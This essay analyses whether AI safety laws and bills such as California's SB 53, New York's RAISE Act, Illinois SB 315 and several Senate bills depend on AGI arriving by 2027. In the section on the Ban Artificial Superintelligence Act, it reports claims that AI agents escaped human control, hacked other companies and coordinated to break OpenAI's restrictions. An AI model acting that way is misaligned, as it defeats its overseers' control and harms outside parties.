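# Will AI safety laws last if AGI does not arrive on the predicted date?

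## What does it mean for an AI law to rest on a forecast, and for a law to last?

A frontier AI law regulates the developers of the most capable AI models to prevent catastrophic harm, such as a biological attack that an AI system helped to plan, or a system that people can no longer control. California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, is the best-known American example. The European Union's AI Act places comparable duties on developers of the largest general models.

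One of several reasons supporters give for AI safety laws is that artificial general intelligence (AGI) may arrive by about 2027, so the rules need to be in place before then. AGI means AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive work. If 2027 ends without it, legislators might repeal the laws, or officials might quietly stop applying them. As of December 2026, AGI may still arrive on time, so any claim about a missed date is conditional.

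### AGI and frontier models

People who write about AGI don't all mean the same thing by it. Trent Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, defines it as technology that can do complex knowledge work at or above the human level. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, bases his forecast in *Situational Awareness*, chapter *I. From GPT-4 to AGI* (2024), on a narrower standard, models that can do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. Helen Toner (2025), a former member of OpenAI's board, mostly avoids the term in *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short*, arguing that experts use it in such different ways that it confuses more than it clarifies.

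The disagreement over definitions affects whether a forecast counts as correct. Suppose that at the end of 2027 a model can run AI experiments as well as a good engineer but is unreliable at much other office work. Aschenbrenner could fairly say his forecast was correct, and someone using the broader definition could fairly disagree.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models of its time. That standard changes every few months, so a legislature needs something it can measure, and California chose computation. Its law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations (such as single additions or multiplications). *Situational Awareness* estimates that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, was trained with between 8 × 10^24 and 4 × 10^25. California's threshold applies regardless of when AGI arrives.

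### Where the 2027 date came from

Three texts did much to popularize the year. The first was Aschenbrenner's, a 165-page work published in June 2024. The Axios article *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) summarized it in ten takeaways for general readers and called it a synthesis of high-level conversations in Silicon Valley.

Aschenbrenner counts tenfold increases, or orders of magnitude, in the resources behind AI models. He judges that GPT-2, from 2019, had roughly the abilities of a preschooler, and GPT-4 those of a smart high schooler. Projecting the same resources to the end of 2027, he expects bigger computers to add two or perhaps three orders of magnitude, and better algorithms to add between one and three. He expects the two together to produce about a 100,000-fold increase in effective compute, which is raw computing power adjusted for how efficiently the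 algorithms use it. He also expects gains from what he calls "unhobbling", such as giving a chatbot tools and letting it act as an agent. He argues that if the last jump of this size took models from a preschooler's abilities to a high schooler's, the next could plausibly produce a model as capable as an expert colleague.

The projection of inputs is firmer than the step from inputs to job skills, which rests on the schoolchild analogy. Aschenbrenner himself calls that analogy difficult and flawed, and he also acknowledges that a shortage of training text could slow progress. Kannegieter objected at the time that a competent high schooler could do many jobs that GPT-4 could not.

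The second text, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), supplied the slogan. It is a month-by-month scenario in which a fictional company, OpenBrain, uses its models to speed up AI research. Kokotajlo and colleagues write in the foreword that much of it is guesswork and that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, could plausibly arrive by the end of the decade, which is a looser claim than the title suggests.

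Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, explained the choice of 2027 in episode 50 of AXRP (2026), a podcast on AI safety research. When the team began writing, the timeline roughly matched the median forecast of the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo. By publication his median had moved later, but the team still regarded 2027 as one of the most likely years. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, in April 2025 Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031.

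The mode of a forecast is the single most likely year for AGI, while the median is the date by which the forecaster sees an even chance that AGI has arrived. Suppose a forecaster gives 2027 a 15 percent chance and every other year less. Then 2027 is the most likely year, but there is still an 85 percent chance that AGI arrives in some other year or never. This forecaster would expect 2027 to pass without AGI, and would not have been wrong if it did.

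The third text came from a company that builds the models. In March 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sent the White House its recommendations for a national AI plan, and wrote in its public summary that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. It avoided the word AGI and listed four properties instead:

- intellectual ability that matches or exceeds a Nobel Prize winner's in most disciplines
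- the ability to use every interface open to a person doing digital work
- the ability to reason through complex tasks for hours, days or even weeks
- the ability to control laboratory equipment, robots and manufacturing tools through digital connections

In its full submission, Anthropic (2025) compares such AI to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" and is more tentative about the date, saying these systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, gave an even wider range in a statement that Forethought's *Broad Timelines* quotes, putting their arrival possibly by 2026 or 2027 and almost certainly by 2030.

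None of these people promised AGI in 2027, and their original texts include hedges. But a politician defending or attacking a law will usually say "AGI by 2027" because it is much easier to use than a probability distribution. Experts also disagreed about the date. Forethought cites Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, whose median estimate for the full automation of remote work was 2045.

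The early date has not been discredited, though. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared a range of forecasts with AI progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters (people with strong records at predicting world events) and AI experts had both expected slower progress. Those who had been too optimistic were mostly company leaders, and they were only slightly off.

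### Four places for a forecast

A dated justification for a law depends on something happening by a stated or implied date, while a capability-based justification depends on what AI systems have already been shown to do. "We need this before AGI arrives in 2027" is dated. "Models on sale today can find ways to break into computer systems" is capability-based, and if it is true now, it will still be true in 2028.

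The sooner AGI is expected, the more drastic the measures that seem reasonable. Kannegieter argues that if AGI is three years off, governments can talk themselves into nationalizing laboratories or banning certain large models outright, and that an extra decade would make such desperate acts unnecessary. His technical case against AGI by 2027 now looks weak, since he wrote that language models can't reason, but this point doesn't depend on it. It also suggests that a missed date would do less to undermine modest laws, such as a duty to report serious accidents, which is about as useful on a long timeline as on a short one.

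How much damage a failed forecast does also depends on where in the lawmaking it sits. There are four places to look.

The first is the operative provisions, the parts of a law that create duties, powers or penalties. For example, Section 1535 of the US defense policy act for fiscal year 2026 orders the Pentagon to set up a committee and plan for AI systems that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence" (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")*, 2025). Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, contrasts this section with the act's many provisions on current AI capabilities.

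A missed date would do this committee little harm, since it can plan for systems that merely approach AGI. But if a law's duties began only once AGI existed, developers would have no duties under it until then, and they would have every reason to argue about whether AGI had arrived. Congress left AGI undefined in section 1535, which hardly matters for a planning committee inside the Defense Department but would matter a great deal in a law that fined companies.

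The second place a forecast can appear is in legislative findings, the statements of fact or opinion that a legislature puts in a law to explain why it acted. The findings in California's SB 53, for instance, express concern that advanced AI could pose catastrophic risks, but they don't name a year. If legislators had written that AGI was likely by 2027 and it did not arrive by then, every duty in the law would remain as binding as before. But opponents could quote the forecast in the next debate, and perhaps in court.

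A forecast can also shape a deadline or a sunset clause, which ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. In Section 1535, the committee's report is due on January 31, 2027, and the whole section lapses on December 31, 2027. The earlier Senate bill, in the version on congress.wiki, has the same end date. Congress gave no reason for that date in the section, so one can't infer that anybody had an AGI forecast in mind. But a sunset does shift the burden of assembling a majority from opponents who want to repeal a law to supporters who want to keep it. If the sunset date matches the forecast and AGI hasn't arrived, supporters need that majority when the forecast looks worst. If they failed to get it and AGI came a year late, the law would already have lapsed.

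The last category is the speeches, letters and campaigns around a bill, such as Anthropic's submission, which gave a date and then asked for "decisive action" in six areas. These have no legal force, so a wrong forecast in them can't directly weaken any statute. It hurts the standing of the people who made it, and they are often the same people who will be asking for the next law. Two of Anthropic's six requests were for 50 gigawatts of new power by 2027 and for faster government adoption of AI, so the date served as an argument for building AI faster as well as for controlling it.

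### How a law fails

A durable law stays in force, keeps its substance, and has officials who apply it. A law can lose any of these, and each loss involves different people.

| Kind of failure | What happens | What is left |
|---|---|---|
| Repeal | The legislature votes to delete the law | Nothing |
| Weakening by amendment | The legislature narrows the law's scope, cuts its penalties or postpones its duties | The same title with less under it |
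| Preemption | Congress passes a federal law that overrides state laws on the subject | State text without force |
| Expiry | A sunset date arrives and nobody renews the law | Nothing |
| Defeat in court | A judge strikes down all or part of the law | Whatever parts the judge spares |
| Nonenforcement | The authorities do not apply the law | The full text |
| Ridicule | Critics discredit the law's rationale, and legislators avoid the next bill | The old law, with no successor |

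A count of repeals would therefore miss most of the ways a law can fail. Nonenforcement is especially easy to overlook because the text of the law stays the same. Congress could also preempt California's law even if the state's legislators still supported it.

The table lists ridicule as an outcome, but ridicule can also help cause every other outcome listed. A legislator who would hesitate to repeal a safety law may find it easier once people joke about it, and an agency head who needs to cut something may start with the unit that people laugh at. Material for such jokes already exists. For example, Marc Hyden of the R Street Institute, an American think tank that favors free markets, compared AI fears to the supposed Mayan prophecy for December 2012 in *Is AI doomsday another bust?* (2026).

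A related worry is the false-alarm effect, in which people respond less to warnings after earlier ones proved wrong. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of claims that AGI is near, suggests in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that people may ignore the alarm when true AGI does arrive.

### The worry, premise by premise

Put as an argument, the worry runs like this:

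1. Supporters sold the law on a date.
2. The date passes without AGI.
3. The public and legislators notice.
4. They blame the law.
5. They have both the power and the will to undo it.

If all five hold, the law fails in one of the ways in the table. The argument needs all five, and that makes it weaker than it sounds when someone tells it as a story. Give each premise an 80 percent chance, assuming that the ones before it hold, and the chance of the whole chain is about one in three. (The 80 percent is only an illustration. Nobody has measured these.)

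The first premise is open to dispute even among people who fear AGI. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* quotes Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who has long warned about uncontrollable AI, as saying that the case for concern "isn't about imminence". Others treat the date as a test. *Consider chilling out in 2028* (Valentine, 2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes that people who focus on AI doom should seriously reconsider if 2028 arrives and things feel much as they did in mid-2025.

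The second premise is stronger than the worry requires. Politically, it matters whether people believe the forecast has failed, and they can believe that before the predicted date. Obsolete quotes Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, calling the notion of imminent AGI "effectively proven wrong" after the disappointing launch of OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, more than two years before the end of 2027.

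The fourth premise looks like the shakiest of the five, because people could blame many things other than safety laws. When Kokotajlo's forecast moved later, Marcus wrote in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that much needed to be reconsidered. He meant national policy as a whole and an economy that was being rebuilt around AGI at enormous expense, and did not single out safety laws. A voter who feels misled about AGI might blame the forecasters, or blame the companies that raised money on the promise of AGI and want them regulated more.

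The fifth premise depends on the institutions involved, since the people who lose faith in a law may not be the ones who decide whether it survives. Even if the argument fails, courts or economic rivalry could bring down a law while every forecast behind it still held. The following sections test each premise, starting with how much, if at all, the laws and bills depend on the predicted date.

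## Which AI safety laws and bills depend on AGI arriving soon?

Hardly any AI safety laws or bills depend on AGI arriving soon. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have imposed duties on developers of the most capable models, and none of their legislatures justified those duties by saying AGI was near. Congress named AGI in Section 1535 of the 2026 defense act, but that section binds only the Pentagon. A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in March 2026 contains predictions with deadlines, though they are about jobs rather than AGI as such.

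### Three states with one template

California's SB 53 came first. Its full text, in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), opens with sixteen findings, four of which relate to forecasts.

In finding (j), the legislature expresses concern that advanced AI "could have capabilities that pose catastrophic risks" unless companies develop it carefully, and gives hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as examples. In (k), it reasons that the frontier is changing fast, so the state needs a law to track it and alert the public to serious risks. In (n), it says that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may come to pose significant catastrophic risk, and that the state may then need more legislation. In (o), it cites the governor's expert report on frontier AI and testimony at legislative hearings as evidence of advances in capability that could pose such risks.

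None of the four mentions AGI or a year. Finding (n) comes closest to a forecast, but the legislature wrote "may" and set no deadline, so it can't be proved wrong on any particular date.

These reasons are neither clearly dated nor clearly capability-based. A legislature that writes "could" is acting on a possibility that stays open, not predicting an event by a certain year or reporting what models have already done. In finding (l), the legislature gives a more concrete reason, which is that the major developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily, but not all of them report consistently enough to protect the public. Both reasons would still hold if AGI did not arrive on the predicted date. Many years without a serious accident would weaken the first reason more, but gradually, and regardless of what forecasters had said about 2027.

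The operative provisions don't depend on AGI either. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and follow it, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

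SB 53 has no sunset clause. Its computing threshold is the part most likely to become outdated, so the law requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by January 1, 2027 and every year afterwards, whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The legislature would still have to vote on any change, but the yearly recommendations give it a routine way to correct the law's scope without debating again whether California should have the law.

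California's Office of Emergency Services also begins its yearly reports on safety incidents involving frontier models on January 1, 2027. AGI forecasters made that year famous, but a missed date will hardly matter if the reports describe many incidents. If they contain almost nothing for several years, opponents will have a better argument than the missed date.

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on December 19, 2025, after negotiating an amendment that lawmakers would pass later. The state Senate approved the amendment 58 to 1, according to PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828*. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the governor signed it on March 27, 2026, and that the law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

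The amendment replaced the original text with one very close to California's. As amended, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has ten findings. Finding 7 is California's finding (j) without the examples, and New York has no counterpart to (n), so its findings contain even less that resembles a forecast. From January 2028, a new office in the Department of Financial Services must report every year on safety incidents and recommend any updates to the law.

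The sponsor's announcement was more urgent than the statute. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* cites a growing expert consensus that the "policy window to address severe risks may close soon". It also quotes the International AI Safety Report, a review by advisers from 30 countries, on the dangers of "near-future" systems. This argument depends on timing, though again it includes no year. If 2028 looks much like 2026, an opponent could quote the announcement against the people who campaigned for the law, but the law's own findings contain no such sentence.

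SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, has no findings and goes straight from its title to its definitions. Illinois legislators do include findings in some AI bills. Another Illinois proposal, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, opens with findings that begin much like California's.

The Illinois legislature would not have chosen SB 315's start dates if it had expected AGI by the end of 2027 and wanted the main rules in place beforehand. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but large developers don't have to publish a safety framework or begin hiring an independent auditor every year until January 1, 2028. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the audit requirement as the first such mandate in any state.

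Illinois SB 315 passed the Senate 52 to 5 on May 21, 2026 and the House 110 to 0 six days later, with Republican leaders among its sponsors (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6. He said he did so because Congress and the president had been unwilling to pass similar legislation, the Daily Herald reported. Senator Mary Edly-Allen, the chief sponsor, told the Illinois Senate Democrats that the law was about having safeguards "before a preventable catastrophe occurs". Neither reason stops applying at the end of 2027, though Pritzker's would if Congress passed similar legislation.

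Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that all three state laws share the same core template. A developer that won repeal in one state would therefore still have nearly the same duties in the other two. But an argument that could defeat one of the laws would probably be useful against the others.

### The European Union's recitals

The reasons for the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, are set out in its recitals, numbered paragraphs that come before the articles and create no duties of their own. The relevant recitals concern general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning risk that comes from the abilities of the most advanced models and could spread widely through society. Recital 110 links this risk to a model's capabilities and reach. Its examples include help with chemical and biological weapons, offensive hacking, models that copy themselves,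 and difficulty keeping models under human control.

The EU AI Act doesn't mention AGI or predict when advances in AI will happen. Its rules for the most capable models apply to those with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models of the day. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure. The European Commission can change that number as technology moves, and it must report on the Act as a whole by August 2029 and every four years after that. If AI progress stopped tomorrow, some models would still be the most advanced, and their developers would still have duties.

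### The Pentagon's committee on AGI

Section 1535 of the defense act is the exception among enacted laws because its operative provisions refer to AGI. Even so, lawmakers backed away from the term before passing it. A bill that Senator Mike Rounds introduced in July 2025 (U.S. Senate, 2025) would have created an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee". The version Congress enacted that December calls it the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee and broadens its subject to systems more advanced than any that exist, up to and including AGI. The law doesn't define AGI, so DefenseScoop (2025) used IBM's definition, under which an AI system would match or exceed human abilities "across any task". By that standard, an AGI forecast could fail even if AI transformed most of the military's work.

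According to AGORA's copy of the section, the committee's duties include analyzing the "forecasted trajectory" of AI across several time horizons. Congress ordered the Pentagon to make forecasts without adopting a forecast of its own.

The committee also has work that doesn't depend on an American company building AGI. It must assess what adversaries are doing, including any attempt to reach AGI. In March 2026 Senator Jim Banks wrote to the defense secretary about the committee's importance for competition with China (Office of Sen. Jim Banks, *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies*, 2026). That concern would remain if the predicted date passed without AGI, as long as China kept developing advanced AI.

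The section may have an end date simply because a committee set up to study something often disbands after it reports. Unless Congress extends it, the section will lapse at the end of 2027, even if AGI has arrived. There is some interest in more work of this kind. An amendment from June 2026, on file with the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), would give the Pentagon an "AGI Preparedness Initiative".

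### A bill with deadlines in its findings

The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate on March 25, 2026, is the best candidate for a law that rests on failed forecasts. It would halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centers across the country. To justify this, Sanders filled the bill's findings with statements by and about ten prominent people, mostly technology executives. Four of the ten entries contain a prediction with a time limit.

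The bill doesn't record when each person made the prediction. But nobody can have made it after the bill's introduction, so counting from that day gives the latest possible deadline:

| Who | Prediction | Latest deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Mustafa Suleyman, head of Microsoft AI | AI will fully automate most white-collar work within 12 to 18 months | September 2027 |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs in 1 to 5 years | March 2031 |
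| Bill Gates | Over the next decade, AI will mean that humans aren't needed "for most things" | March 2036 |
| Jim Farley, head of Ford | AI will eliminate half of US white-collar jobs within a decade | March 2036 |

Only Suleyman's prediction has a deadline before 2028. It is also the closest to a forecast of AGI, because a system that could do most white-collar work would nearly match people at cognitive work in general. Amodei wrote "could", so his prediction would not be false if the jobs survived. Most of the other entries have no deadline. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, gives a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI will "wipe us out", and a year without a catastrophe would not disprove that.

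Suppose Congress had passed the bill, and it is now October 2027. Most office workers still have jobs and still do most of the work themselves. Suleyman's prediction has failed. The operative provisions would fare as follows:

- The moratorium would continue. It ends only when Congress has passed laws on the safety review of AI products, on sharing AI's economic gains with workers, and on the local effects of data centers, and when one of those laws expressly ends it.
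- The energy secretary would go on sending Congress quarterly reports on the data centers' use of water and power, their emissions, and the jobs they provide.
- The ban on exporting computing hardware for AI data centers to countries without comparable laws would stay in force.

So no provision would lapse if the prediction failed. Even the finding would technically remain true, because Sanders worded it to say that experts and industry leaders "have warned" of catastrophic consequences, and Suleyman did make the statement.

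That wording would help little in a political argument. All four dated predictions are about work, so the condition easiest to ridicule is the one requiring Congress to prevent job displacement before construction can resume. An opponent could reasonably ask why the country should wait for a remedy to losses that hadn't happened. The conditions about electricity bills, pollution and local consent would be much easier to defend, because residents can see these things for themselves.

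The bill also has no sunset clause, so if it became law, its opponents would need a majority to repeal it. That would make it hard to remove, at least on paper, even though a failed forecast would make it very easy to mock. So far, the Senate has only referred the bill to committee.

### Two proposals about superintelligence

On September 29, 2025, U.S. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. Instead of findings, the bill has a "sense of Congress", a formal statement of opinion, that the country needs a testing program "as artificial intelligence advances toward human-level capabilities in virtually all domains". This phrase describes AGI without naming it. The senators assume that AI is advancing toward AGI but don't say when it will arrive, so their assumption would survive if 2027 passed without AGI but would look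 poor if AI stalled for a decade.

As in California, developers' duties under the bill depend on how much computation they use to train a system. Developers of a system trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part in a Department of Energy testing program, hand over code, training data and other materials on request, and keep the system off the market until they complied. The fine would be at least $1 million per day.

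The bill defines artificial superintelligence as AI that can work autonomously for long stretches toward broad objectives, match or exceed human cognition across most domains, and potentially modify itself in ways that might plausibly escape human control. Superintelligence doesn't trigger any company's duties, but the concept matters for what the Department of Energy must tell Congress, including options for what to do "if artificial superintelligence seems likely to arise". One option is nationalization, the sort of drastic step that Kannegieter feared short timelines would make seem acceptable. Hawley and Blumenthal make nationalization depend on a judgment about test results rather than on a date.

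The testing program would end seven years after enactment unless Congress renewed it. If the president signed the bill in early 2027, the renewal vote would come around 2034, years after a missed 2027 date for AGI would be most embarrassing. Oddly, the sunset covers only the program. The duty to take part in it is in another section with no end date, though that duty would presumably mean little without a program. LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* lists no action on the bill after its referral to committee.

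On September 3, 2026, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced plans for a stricter bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence, and would pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency has rules and a review process in place. Individuals who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call "the corporate death penalty".

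*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, defines a system as superintelligent if it matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The first test describes something close to AGI, and it is much easier to meet than Hawley and Blumenthal's three characteristics together. Depending on how a court read "broad range", it might cover some models already on sale. Sanders and Casar's announcement refers to systems that "surpass human intelligence", which is a stricter test.

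The word "superintelligence" has also become less useful. President Trump now uses "Super intelligence" as a new label for AI in general (Croxton, 2026, *'Super Intelligence'*), and the White House followed with an executive order on the subject (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). If the government calls today's chatbots super intelligence, a ban on superintelligence has to depend entirely on the definition in its text.

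The sponsors of a bill to ban artificial superintelligence justified it with recent events rather than predictions, and those events will still have happened if AGI has not arrived by the start of 2028. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, cited admissions by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their AI systems had escaped human control and hacked other companies. It said that more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet and coordinated to break the company's restrictions, and that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover this. It also accused the companies of failing to act on earlier promises to stop development if their technology outpaced their safeguards.

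The incidents in which agents broke into other companies' systems are a good reason for the plan to require inspecting such agents before release. Supporting its permanent ban on superintelligence also requires believing that superintelligence is possible and that nobody could control it, but not that it will arrive by a particular date.

If AGI did not arrive on the predicted date, the pause would probably come under more pressure than the ban. If superintelligence turned out to be far off, banning it would cost companies little, since they couldn't build it anyway. The pause would cost them money from the first day. Sanders and Casar's summary includes no fixed end date for the pause, so companies would have to wait for a new agency to be ready, and their lobbyists could make the obvious argument that the emergency never came.

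### How far the first premise holds

The worry about failed forecasts assumes that supporters promoted the law by citing a date for AGI's arrival. The texts of the enacted laws that regulate companies don't support that assumption. A statute can't show why each legislator voted for it, and some of the Californians who backed SB 53 may have read *Situational Awareness* and had 2027 in mind. But critics would find it much harder to hold a private motive against a law than a sentence in its findings, and the Illinois timetable suggests that at least one legislature was not in a hurry.

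The idea that AI safety legislation depends on AGI arriving soon is more plausible for bills than for enacted laws, but it is still a stretch. Sanders's moratorium bill includes one prediction, about white-collar work, that expires in 2027, alongside others that run for years or have no deadline. Hawley and Blumenthal expect progress toward human-level AI but don't say when. Specific dates are easy to find in advocacy, such as Anthropic's submission to the White House, but Anthropic was requesting a national plan there, not arguing for any of the laws in the table.

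| Law or bill | Status | Stated reason | Dates, reviews and sunsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Enacted September 2025 | Advanced AI could pose catastrophic risks; company reporting is inconsistent | Yearly review of definitions from January 2027; no sunset |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed December 2025, amended March 2026 | Nearly the same as California's | In force January 2027; yearly report with recommended updates from January 2028 |
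| Illinois SB 315 | Signed July 2026 | None in the text; the sponsor spoke of preventing a catastrophe | In force January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028; yearly report with recommended updates from January 2029 |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Adopted 2024 | Systemic risk that grows with capabilities and reach | Commission report by August 2029, then every four years |
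| Section 1535, FY2026 defense act | Enacted December 2025 | None in the text; the committee prepares for AI up to and including AGI | Report due January 31, 2027; sunset December 31, 2027 |
| AI Data Center Moratorium Act | Introduced March 2026 | Warnings by experts and executives, four with time limits | No sunset; ends only through later laws |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Announced September 2026 | Recent loss-of-control incidents; unkept company promises | No date or sunset in the sponsors' summary |
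| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Introduced September 2025 | AI is advancing toward human-level capabilities | Yearly updates to its plan for federal oversight; program ends after seven years unless renewed |

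## Will it be clear, after 2027, whether the forecasts were wrong?

It probably won't be clear after 2027 whether the forecasts were wrong, unless AI progress stalls badly or speeds up enough to end the argument. Forecasters stated their views as probabilities, have changed them several times since, and don't agree on what would count as AGI. So the end of 2027 is unlikely to be the public deadline that people worried about failed forecasts expect, when everyone will see whether AGI has arrived.

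### How much a miss would count

In November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to *AI 2027* repeating that 2027 had been their most likely year for AGI, not their median. At the launch, co-author Scott Alexander suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that readers treat it as roughly an 80th percentile fast scenario, meaning that events had about a one-in-five chance of moving at least that quickly.

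Even a hedged forecast can lose credibility if its date passes without AGI. Suppose one forecaster gave AGI a 40 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2027, another gave it 90 percent, and it doesn't arrive. The first had given that outcome a 60 percent chance and the second only 10 percent, so the result favors the first six to one. Someone who had trusted them equally should now put about 86 percent of that trust in the first.

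A skeptic who gave AGI a 10 percent chance would have put 90 percent on a miss, compared with the first forecaster's 60 percent. That ratio is only 1.5 to one, so after a miss, a reader who had trusted the two equally would favor the skeptic by only 60–40. A miss would badly damage the credibility of the forecaster who gave AGI a 90 percent chance, but it would hardly help anyone choose between the other two.

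The leading forecasters are closer to that second comparison than to the first. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a podcast episode from late November, Patel (2026) asked Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, how likely it was that AI would be more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil said around 20 percent and Kokotajlo said more than 50. If 2029 begins without such AI, the evidence will favor Erdil's forecast by at least 1.6 to one, which counts somewhat against Kokotajlo's forecast but is far from refuting it.

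Few legislators will do this calculation, and people who repeat a forecast tend to drop its hedges. Early in the episode, Kokotajlo says AI research is slightly more likely than not to be fully automated in 2027, but adds that it might take until 2028 or 2029. Patel writes in the introduction that Kokotajlo "expects superintelligence next year". The two statements are compatible, since Kokotajlo thinks automated research would probably speed up progress a great deal, but Patel leaves out the uncertainty, and an opponent of a safety bill would have no reason to mention it.

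### Dates that moved both ways

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, defines AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The medians below come from the group's record of its forecasts, except the one in the last row, which was calculated by subtracting the shift of about a year and a half reported in the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

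| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025, at publication | 2028 | 2031 |
| July and August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Some newspapers, including The Guardian and The Independent, overstated how far the forecast slipped in 2025. They compared the old most likely year with the output of a new model that used median settings, which is a different kind of number.

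In 2026 the forecast dates moved closer again. By April, Kokotajlo and Lifland had concluded that AI's coding abilities were doubling faster than they had thought, and Kokotajlo was also impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model. In February, *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) had found that measurable real-world progress was at about 65 percent of the pace in their own scenario. In August the AI Futures Project raised that estimate to between 70 and 90 percent and moved its dates slightly earlier again.

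The largest change came on November 10, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, gave a 35 to 65 percent chance, depending on the forecaster, that AGI as they define it would arrive before 2028. All of them now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, meaning AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given even odds that such an AI would arrive before 2029.

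Forecasters who learn from evidence have to change their forecasts, though changing them this often looks evasive, and opponents have said so. A date that only ever moved later would be suspicious, because anyone who could predict that next year's forecast would be later than this year's should already have chosen a later date. These dates moved later by more than two years and then moved earlier.

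In January 2026 Kokotajlo expected 2027 to end without AGI, so that outcome would not have counted against his forecast. Since the November update, it would count against the team's forecasts, modestly for members near 35 percent and more for those near 65. The update's subtitle says the intelligence explosion (a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in AI's abilities) looks set for 2027 "after all", and people will remember that better than the range of probabilities.

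Since August, the AI Futures Project has made its forecasts conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible. If governments or companies deliberately slow it down in 2027, the forecast will go untested. This is a sensible way to forecast because it separates a question about technology from one about politics, but it would sound like an excuse in a legislative hearing.

### The evidence in late 2026

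The most widely quoted evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. It measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete half the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had reached 27 hours.

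If that continues until January 2028, the figure will double three to four more times, to about 350 hours, or roughly two months of full-time work. A software company using such a model might well think AGI had arrived. But the model would still fail half of the tasks of that length, and METR's figure would be little evidence of whether it could run a school or negotiate a contract.

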